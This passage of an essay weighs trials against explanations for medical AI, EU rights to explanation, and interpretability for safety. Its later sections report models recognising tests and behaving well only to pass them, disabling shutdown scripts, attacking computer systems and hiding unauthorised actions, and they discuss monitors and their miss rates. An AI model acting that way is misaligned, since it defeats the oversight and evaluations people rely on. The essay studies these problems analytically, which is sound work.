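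*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result from patients who had recently had a heart attack to people with many other heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. The death rates can't show which other patients would be at risk. Working that out without another trial requires some idea of how the drugs killed.

### Handwashing without a theory

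The opposite mistake is to reject something that works because nobody can explain it. In the 1840s Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in the first, and midwives in the second. In 1846, 11.4 percent of mothers in the first clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, and 2.8 percent in the second. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in the first clinic, ruled out crowding and several other explanations. Then a colleague died of a similar illness after a student cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying matter from corpses to the mothers on their hands, and in May 1847 he made everyone in the clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. In 1848 the death rates were 1.27 percent in the first clinic and 1.33 percent in the second.

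Many leading doctors were unconvinced. They attributed the fever to bad air or to a combination of causes, and they knew of nothing on a doctor's hands that could do so much harm. Carl Levy, an obstetrician in Copenhagen, thought it unlikely that enough harmful matter could collect around a student's fingernails to kill a patient. Handwashing became routine only decades later, after the work of Louis Pasteur, Joseph Lister and Robert Koch had provided a mechanism.

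The delay had causes besides the lack of a clear mechanism. Semmelweis proposed only a vague one, didn't publish a full account until 1861, and insulted his critics. But the fall in deaths was large and began soon after the washing did, and washing cost almost nothing. Doctors had good reason to adopt it while they argued about the theory.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine takes both evidence that the cause makes a difference, such as a lower death rate among treated patients, and evidence that a mechanism connects the cause to the effect. Defenders of this view add that researchers need good reason to believe a mechanism exists, but don't need to know its details. A large, careful trial can provide both kinds of evidence, because it makes chance and bias unlikely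 explanations of the result.

An experiment from 2001 shows why people want to know the mechanism behind a result. Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections four to ten years earlier. He randomly divided them into two groups and arranged for someone to pray for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and the differences were statistically significant. Most readers put the result down to chance because they knew of no mechanism by which prayer could change the past.

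Critics such as Jeremy Howick reply that doctors have rightly accepted many treatments based on trials alone, while reasoning from mechanisms has a poor record. The heart drugs are one of his examples. He accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence if it has no large gaps and takes the body's complexity into account, but it rarely meets that standard.

If Russo and Williamson's thesis requires a detailed mechanism, lithium is a counterexample. If a good trial is enough to show that some mechanism exists, requiring evidence of a mechanism adds little to the thesis's first requirement. The thesis seems most useful as advice about extending a result to new cases, since a trial shows what happened to the people in it, but we need to know the mechanism to tell who else is similar in the relevant way.

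Some mechanism leads from a neural network's input to its output, but it may not involve the disease. Even an incomplete explanation, if it showed that the COVID-19 networks relied partly on X-ray markers, would have given new hospitals reason not to expect the accuracy that the networks reached in testing.

### The dispute over medical AI

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) developed a position close to London's. They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's output if it comes from a process that reliably gives correct outputs. Formal checks and validation, tests of whether results hold up when conditions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge of the methods can all show that a process is reliable. They don't think transparency can replace these, because an explanation generated by a second algorithm is only as trustworthy as that algorithm.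 They also say that reliability doesn't settle what a doctor ought to do, since a patient may not want chemotherapy even if the system correctly predicts that it would prolong their life.

In the same year, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called explanations of individual medical decisions a "false hope", at least with current methods. They particularly criticised heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. A heat map may show that a network relied on part of the left lung, but it doesn't show what the network found there. Doctors tend to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough testing in different populations, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers looking for faults.

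Boris Babic and colleagues made a related argument in *Science* in 2021. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they distinguish interpretable AI, which makes decisions with a function people can read, from explainable AI, which adds a readable function that approximates a black box. With explainable AI, the black box still makes the decision, so the explanation may give reasons that played no part in it. Babic and colleagues doubt that such explanations make anyone more accountable.

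*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* answers that approximations can still improve users' working understanding of a system, make doctors who use it more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. This argument resembles Fleisher's defence of simplified models. Experiments have begun to show whether approximations make doctors more accurate.

Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* (2022) that clinicians may prefer models that are readable from the start over more accurate black boxes, and that this is a good reason to build such models. London could accept part of this practical argument. He wants trials that compare a system with real alternatives, and a system that doctors ignore will do badly in such a trial however accurate it is.

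Other critics say London leaves out what hospitals owe to patients. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce resources, fair procedure requires explanations as well as accuracy. A patient denied an intensive care bed has a claim to know why. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes a similar point about withdrawing treatment. Families and doctors often end up in dispute because nobody has made clear whether the treatment can't work or the hospital wants to use its resources elsewhere. An unexplained prediction that the patient will die doesn't settle this, although the paper considers whether greater accuracy could make up for the lack of explanation.

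Many of these reasons concern the hospital's policy more than the network's internal workings. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the algorithm predicted future medical costs and less money had been spent on Black patients with the same level of need. The researchers found this by comparing scores with patients' health. Patients who missed out on extra care were owed this short explanation, and an account of individual neurons would not have helped them.

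### What explanations do to doctors' decisions

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen of them measured whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Explanations of the case at hand worked better than general descriptions of the model. In three studies, clinicians were more likely to accept a wrong recommendation when it came with an explanation. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

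The best-known trial is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model in some cases and from a deliberately biased one in others. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table gives the change in the clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points.

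| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so clinicians could see evidence of the bias. Yet the heat maps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the lost diagnostic accuracy, which could easily be chance. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In this case, clinicians had to recognise that highlighted bone meant the model was estimating age.

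Other trials of visual explanations have had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy on their own, 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the predictions. The last increase was not statistically significant.

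A language model can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which should make the explanation easier to use. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Some radiologists worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the radiologists working alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

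Part of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in 80 percent of cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect, though this removed many of the cases where AI could make a difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors catch errors, but their figures give this little support, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30 percent of the time whether or not they saw the reasoning.

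Fluent explanations affect people without medical training more than they affect doctors. Orson Xu and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with skin diagnoses on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that explanations from a language model raised the public's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right, more than any other kind of explanation, but lowered it when the AI was wrong. The effect was much weaker among the doctors.

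Medical training doesn't fully protect doctors from bad advice, even when the advice comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

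But doctors can also improve on bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians shown a single AI-recommended treatment made the best choice 56.3 percent of the time, although the recommended treatment was best only 31.8 percent of the time. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one but better. A few said the advice made them think harder about the patient. Physicians working without AI made the best choice 47.1 percent of the time, so the recommendation may have helped, but the difference was not statistically significant.

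This result complicates both London's standard of accuracy and the case for explanations. The system had looked better than doctors overall on the records of 6,928 earlier patients, but not in the complicated cases where doctors most want help. Its accuracy alone was also a poor predictor of what physicians would decide after seeing its advice. London's call for trials that measure patients' outcomes is therefore more important than his emphasis on accuracy.

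Some hospitals may do better by changing how doctors and AI work together. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person makes the decision when the two disagree. With expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's advice brought no improvement over the advice alone, but this procedure raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

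These trials tested heat maps, highlighted features and text that a model wrote about its own answer, all of which can misdescribe the model's computation. None tested a full explanation, or even a circuit that researchers had confirmed by intervening on the model. The disappointing results are evidence against showing busy doctors the kinds of explanation tested, but they provide little evidence about whether a faithful account would help the people who build a system or decide whether to buy it.

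### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

An aspirin tablet contains the same substance it did in 1899, so old evidence about it still applies. A developer can change a model's weights, its instructions or the software around it several times a year. Suppose that $n$ patients have used a product and none has come to serious harm. The highest rate of harm $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this record satisfies

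$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After a model has been used on 3,000 patients without harm, doctors can be fairly confident that its rate of harm is below one in 1,000. If the developer then replaces the model, that figure applies to the new one only if the two behave alike in the ways that affect patient safety. Testing the new model on the old cases helps to check this, and costs far less than a new drug trial. An explanation could also help if it showed that both models rely on the same signs of disease.

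Regulators approve a drug for a stated use, based on trials in a defined group of patients. Doctors also prescribe drugs for other uses, where the evidence is more uncertain, as flecainide shows. Nearly every use of a general-purpose model is like these unapproved uses, and success at one task is a poor guide to success at another. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 images of 200 skin lesions that doctors had biopsied. Each model chose the correct diagnosis from six options for about 42 percent of the lesions. An image network from 2015, which Lynch had trained further on public skin images, was correct for 62 percent. Both language models mistook an early melanoma for a harmless growth and said the patient could go home. The lesions were unusually hard to diagnose, and the older network had been trained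 specifically on skin images, but a hospital that chose either newer model for its general reputation would have had a less accurate tool for these cases.

A drug also can't react to being in a trial, but patients and doctors can, so investigators use placebos and conceal who is taking what. In some language models, internal readouts show signs that the model treats a situation as a test, even when its written output doesn't mention this. If that changes its behaviour, a trial won't measure how the model will behave with patients in ordinary use. The equivalent of a placebo would be a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, and developers can't be sure they have one without some evidence of what the model represents internally. London's argument doesn't address this problem because he was writing about systems that classify images and records.

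Researchers can also experiment freely on models without harming anyone, which they cannot do when testing drugs on people. This makes partial explanations of models easier to obtain and check than an explanation of how lithium works has been.

London's argument is strongest for a system with fixed weights and one narrow task, such as finding signs of eye disease in retinal photographs. A good trial can justify using such a system even when nobody can explain its outputs, just as trials justified using lithium. The heart drugs also support his point that a plausible explanation can't replace counting deaths. His essay is more restrictive about general-purpose models than people who cite it against explanations may notice. He wanted regulators to limit each system to tasks for which someone has tested its accuracy and reliability, and a chatbot that answers any medical question goes well beyond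 that limit.

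## How much explanation decisions about AI systems need

A hospital choosing a diagnostic system can base much of its decision on a well-run trial. Accuracy figures are less useful to a customer challenging a refusal or an engineer repairing a malfunctioning model. Both can use an explanation that leaves out most of what the model does, but they need it to cover different things, and an error that doesn't matter to one might make the explanation useless to the other.

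### Contesting a decision about oneself

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that organisations explain automated decisions with statements like "you would have been granted the loan if your income had been £36,000". They wanted these counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. An organisation can produce them without looking inside its model.

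If $x$ is the applicant's data, $f$ the model and $y'$ the output the applicant wanted, the method searches for altered data $x'$ that make

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

as small as possible. The first part penalises missing the wanted output, and the search raises $\lambda$ until $f(x')$ is close enough to $y'$. The second part, $d$, measures how much the data had to change. It adds up the changes to each item, after dividing each one by how much that item typically varies between people.

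Suppose a lender gives each applicant the score

$$S = 2 \times \text{income} - \text{debt} + 4 \times \text{years in job} - 12p,$$

with income and debt in thousands of pounds. The value of $p$ is 1 for people in certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves scores of 48 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £20,000, has been in her job for two years and lives in one of those postcodes scores 60 − 20 + 8 − 12 = 36, which is 12 points short. If income typically varies by £10,000, debt by £15,000 and time in a job by four years, she could hear any of the following:

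| You would have got the loan if... | Distance |
|---|---|
| you had earned £36,000 | 0.60 |
| you had been in your job for five years | 0.75 |
| you had owed £8,000 | 0.80 |
| you had lived in another postcode | no obvious measure |

All four are true, and so are countless combinations, such as earning £3,000 more and owing £6,000 less. The method picks income because it has the smallest distance. But if debts typically varied by £24,000, the distance for debt would be 0.50 and the method would pick debt instead, even though the model and the refusal would be the same.

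The choice matters to the applicant. If the lender's records are wrong and she really owes £8,000, the debt counterfactual would let her get the loan, while the income one would give her no reason to check the records. If the postcodes are a stand-in for ethnicity, that is her best ground for complaint, but the lender can leave it out without telling her anything false. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, which helps, but somebody still has to choose which ones to give.

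A counterfactual can describe the model accurately and still be bad advice. If she moves to a new employer who pays £36,000, her years in the job go back to zero, her score is 40, and the lender refuses her again.

An explanation for contesting a decision can therefore leave out how the model does its calculations, but it must include any factor that would make the refusal mistaken or unlawful. It must also be right about this applicant, because a summary that is accurate for 95 percent of applicants doesn't help her if she is among the other 5 percent.

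### What European law requires

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation, although AlgoSoc said opinion leaned towards yes even before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, the information she received showed that she had very good credit, which contradicted the assessment.

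An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also thought she should get a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so she could check whether what she had been told was accurate.

The EU's Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It also held that a company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complete record of the computation therefore doesn't count as an explanation under EU law, and many philosophers reject such a record for much the same reason. The explanation must also be faithful, because it has to describe what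 was "actually applied". An account like the one she first received would fail that requirement however easy it was to read.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but it could cover every item of data, which would make it harder for a lender to mention income and omit postcodes. Where a company objects that the details are trade secrets, as Dun & Bradstreet did, the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes private proceedings as the solution. A court or regulator can then examine material that the customer may not see. This division seems sensible, because an expert may need a formula that means nothing to the customer to check the short explanation the customer receives.

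Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade association, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

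Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR's rules concern decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should matter most when an employee makes the decision with a system's help. Article 86 doesn't require an account of the model's internal workings. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. If so, it would not be enough to tell someone that the system gave them a low score and an employee agreed.

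It is less clear when the right begins. Consumer guidance from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a law amending the Act came into force six days before that date. The law postponed most duties concerning Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Commission's updated text marks no change to it, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, no system is high-risk and so Article 86 covers none.

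### Fixing a fault

To fix a fault in a model, an engineer needs to find a change that removes it without affecting the model's other behaviour. Her explanation of the fault can be wrong about nearly everything else, because she can test the change on new cases.

In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a test with two possible answers per question. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about the same as guessing. A developer might want the model to refuse such a user, but probably not to give a wrong answer while seeming to help.

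The researchers traced the errors to attention. An attention head compares a list of numbers at the current position, called the query, with a list at each earlier position, called a key. The better they match, the more information the head brings forward from that position. Harm-detection features in the keys interacted with refusal features in the query, which reduced the heads' attention to the right answer. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

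Adjusting one feature recovered about 87 percent of the lost accuracy. The explanation based on that feature is incomplete, since about nine questions still went wrong, but it identifies an important cause. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Before using this adjustment as a repair, a developer would have to check what else the feature does, because it presumably also helps the model refuse requests it should refuse.

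Google DeepMind's team has changed its approach, in large part because such partial understanding has produced useful results. In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks almost completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, looks for a measurable task on today's models that can stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

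The team was most disappointed with sparse autoencoders, on which they spent much of 2024. They could improve the scores for how well a small number of features reconstructed a model's activations, but they didn't know what a better score would let them do. A perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful, but there was no sign that the error would ever disappear, and nobody could say that reducing it somewhat would be as useful. They learned much more by trying the features on practical tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

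Other obstacles made complete reverse-engineering look distant. Self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Models also increasingly work over many steps, with random sampling and outside tools, so even a perfect account of one pass through the network would cover only part of what they do. Nanda and his co-authors still see the ambitious programme as "one bet among several", but think it should have to show practical results like any other.

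Their favourite example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was behaving well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on two prompts, one implying a test and one implying a real user, and subtracted the difference:

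$$a' = a - \alpha\,(a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{user}}).$$

The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. This single subtraction worked at least as well as directions taken from sparse autoencoders, and it didn't require an explanation of how the model recognises a test.

This was enough to show that the original 0 percent couldn't be trusted, but not to establish the true rate. Nanda and his co-authors say that the steering only partly removed the problem, so the model may behave even worse when nothing suggests a test. The steering might also have caused some of the bad behaviour directly, and they call checking for such side effects a core difficulty of this work. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions would help show whether the steering had this effect.

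### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Someone who has to predict what a model will do after release needs to know which conditions its behaviour depends on and whether those conditions will still hold, because they can't wait to see whether the explanation works.

A model that disables a script that would have shut it down in the middle of a task might have done so to preserve itself, or because it took finishing the task to be the more important instruction. Both explanations fit what happened, but they imply different behaviour if the operator states that shutting down takes priority, which is the case an operator cares about. The DeepMind team recommends tests of this kind, in which researchers use their explanation to find the smallest change to a prompt that will stop the behaviour. The team used this approach in its own work on models that resist being shut down.

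testingthewaters proposes a minimum standard, which is that an explanation should tell us more about what a model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt. This is harder to meet than it sounds, since anyone can guess that a model will answer a question about Texas with something about Texas. The share of correct predictions can also mislead. An explanation that is right for 99 percent of ordinary prompts may be useless if the remaining 1 percent resemble the conditions the model is about to meet.

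Anthropic's interpretability team also gave prediction as one reason for its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic needs to anticipate how training will affect how future models behave.

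The team's other reasons are more immediate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to find out what was happening inside the model when it acted, or what in the situation led it to act that way. Because recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, Anthropic expects people who read only a model's text to miss more.

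Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to reach, but that translating activations into text, as natural language autoencoders do, is proving practical. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors on deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

These monitors can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, reviewers will have 1,000 false alarms per million, which may be manageable. Missed cases are more serious, because nobody reviews a conversation that the monitor didn't flag. A monitor that misses one sabotage attempt in five would be valuable alongside other checks but inadequate on its own.

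### Ruling out a hidden danger

One good experiment is enough to find a cause. When researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 and saw it misbehave, they learned that its perfect score was misleading, even though they understood very little of the model. But to show that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive its users, they would have to consider every mechanism that could produce deception and every situation that could trigger it, because any they missed could be the exception.

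Good coverage on average doesn't remove this problem. Goodfire's more hopeful estimate leaves 2 to 4 percent of neuron poles in one model unexplained. Two percent of a million neurons is 20,000, and Yavuz changed a model's answer by altering 12. Measures such as reconstruction error have the same weakness, because a mechanism that acts on one input in a million barely affects an average over ordinary text.

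A search that finds nothing is still evidence. Suppose the probability that a model has some dangerous tendency is $p$ before the search, the search would detect it with probability $s$, and it never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

If $p$ is 10 percent, a search that detects half of all such tendencies lowers the probability to about 5 percent. A search that detects 90 percent of them lowers it to about 1 percent, and one that detects 99 percent lowers it to about one in 900.

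Nobody knows $s$ for real dangers, but researchers can estimate it by training a model to have a secret goal and asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. Nanda and his co-authors consider this a good test of understanding, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents with natural language autoencoders did better than other agents at a similar task. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerged during ordinary training, and much easier than one in a model that has learned to avoid detection.

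Searching more of the model also produces more false discoveries, as the dead salmon in the MRI scanner showed. If researchers tested 30 million features for a link with deception, and each unrelated feature had a one in 100,000 chance of appearing linked, about 300 unrelated features would appear linked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also notes that different groups of neuroscientists have reached different results when studying the same question with the same data. Researchers therefore need a separate experiment before concluding that a suspicious feature causes deception.

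Nanda argued in a May 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour are on course to give highly reliable assurance about a very capable system, and that interpretability should be one safeguard among several. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview the same year that he didn't see a realistic way to understand enough of a model's complications to give the robust guarantees some people want. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception as too narrow a goal for the field, and said interpretability is "not a silver bullet".

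Combining safeguards works best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose tests of behaviour miss 20 percent of dangerous models and a monitor of internal activations misses 30 percent. If the failures are independent, only 6 percent escape both. If the monitor misses every model that the tests miss, 20 percent escape, the same as with the tests alone. There is some reason to expect the failures to differ, because a monitor that inspects activations might catch a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test, but how much they differ has to be measured. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

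### The case for still trying to understand everything

Some researchers think the laboratories have given up too soon. In the discussion below the DeepMind team's post, one critic objects to choosing research by its expected benefits within ten years. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and might never have developed them if they had worked only on problems with a foreseeable benefit. The critic worries that a generation of safety researchers now aims only for small reductions in risk, and may forget that a scientific understanding of intelligence was ever a goal.

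Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements can reduce the risk substantially. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity without much regard for consequences is part of how AI became dangerous.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more specific complaint. Under the new approach, researchers test methods that look inside the model against simpler methods that don't, using practical tasks. They then continue the research that did well on those tasks, which may not be the research that produced the most understanding. DeepMind's experience with autoencoders partly supports this worry, since they did worse than simple steering on tasks with a known target but were better at finding the unexpected. Nanda and his co-authors answer that a practical task can itself measure understanding, as the search for a planted goal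 does. That answer is reasonable, but such tasks reward finding something that the organisers know is there.

Complete understanding may also be more achievable than it looked in 2025. Cammarata, who thinks neurons can be understood as they are, proposes having large numbers of AI agents run experiments to test explanations of them. That would help explain more of the neurons, but describing every neuron is still far from knowing what combinations of neurons can do.

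The best argument for the ambitious programme is this asymmetry. Contesting a refusal and repairing a fault don't require a complete explanation, so laboratories lose little for those purposes by giving it up. But assurance that a model contains no hidden danger requires an explanation that covers the whole model, which a series of successful repairs doesn't provide. Until researchers have one, a developer who can't rule out a dangerous tendency has to restrict what the model can do, so that people stay safe even if the tendency is there.
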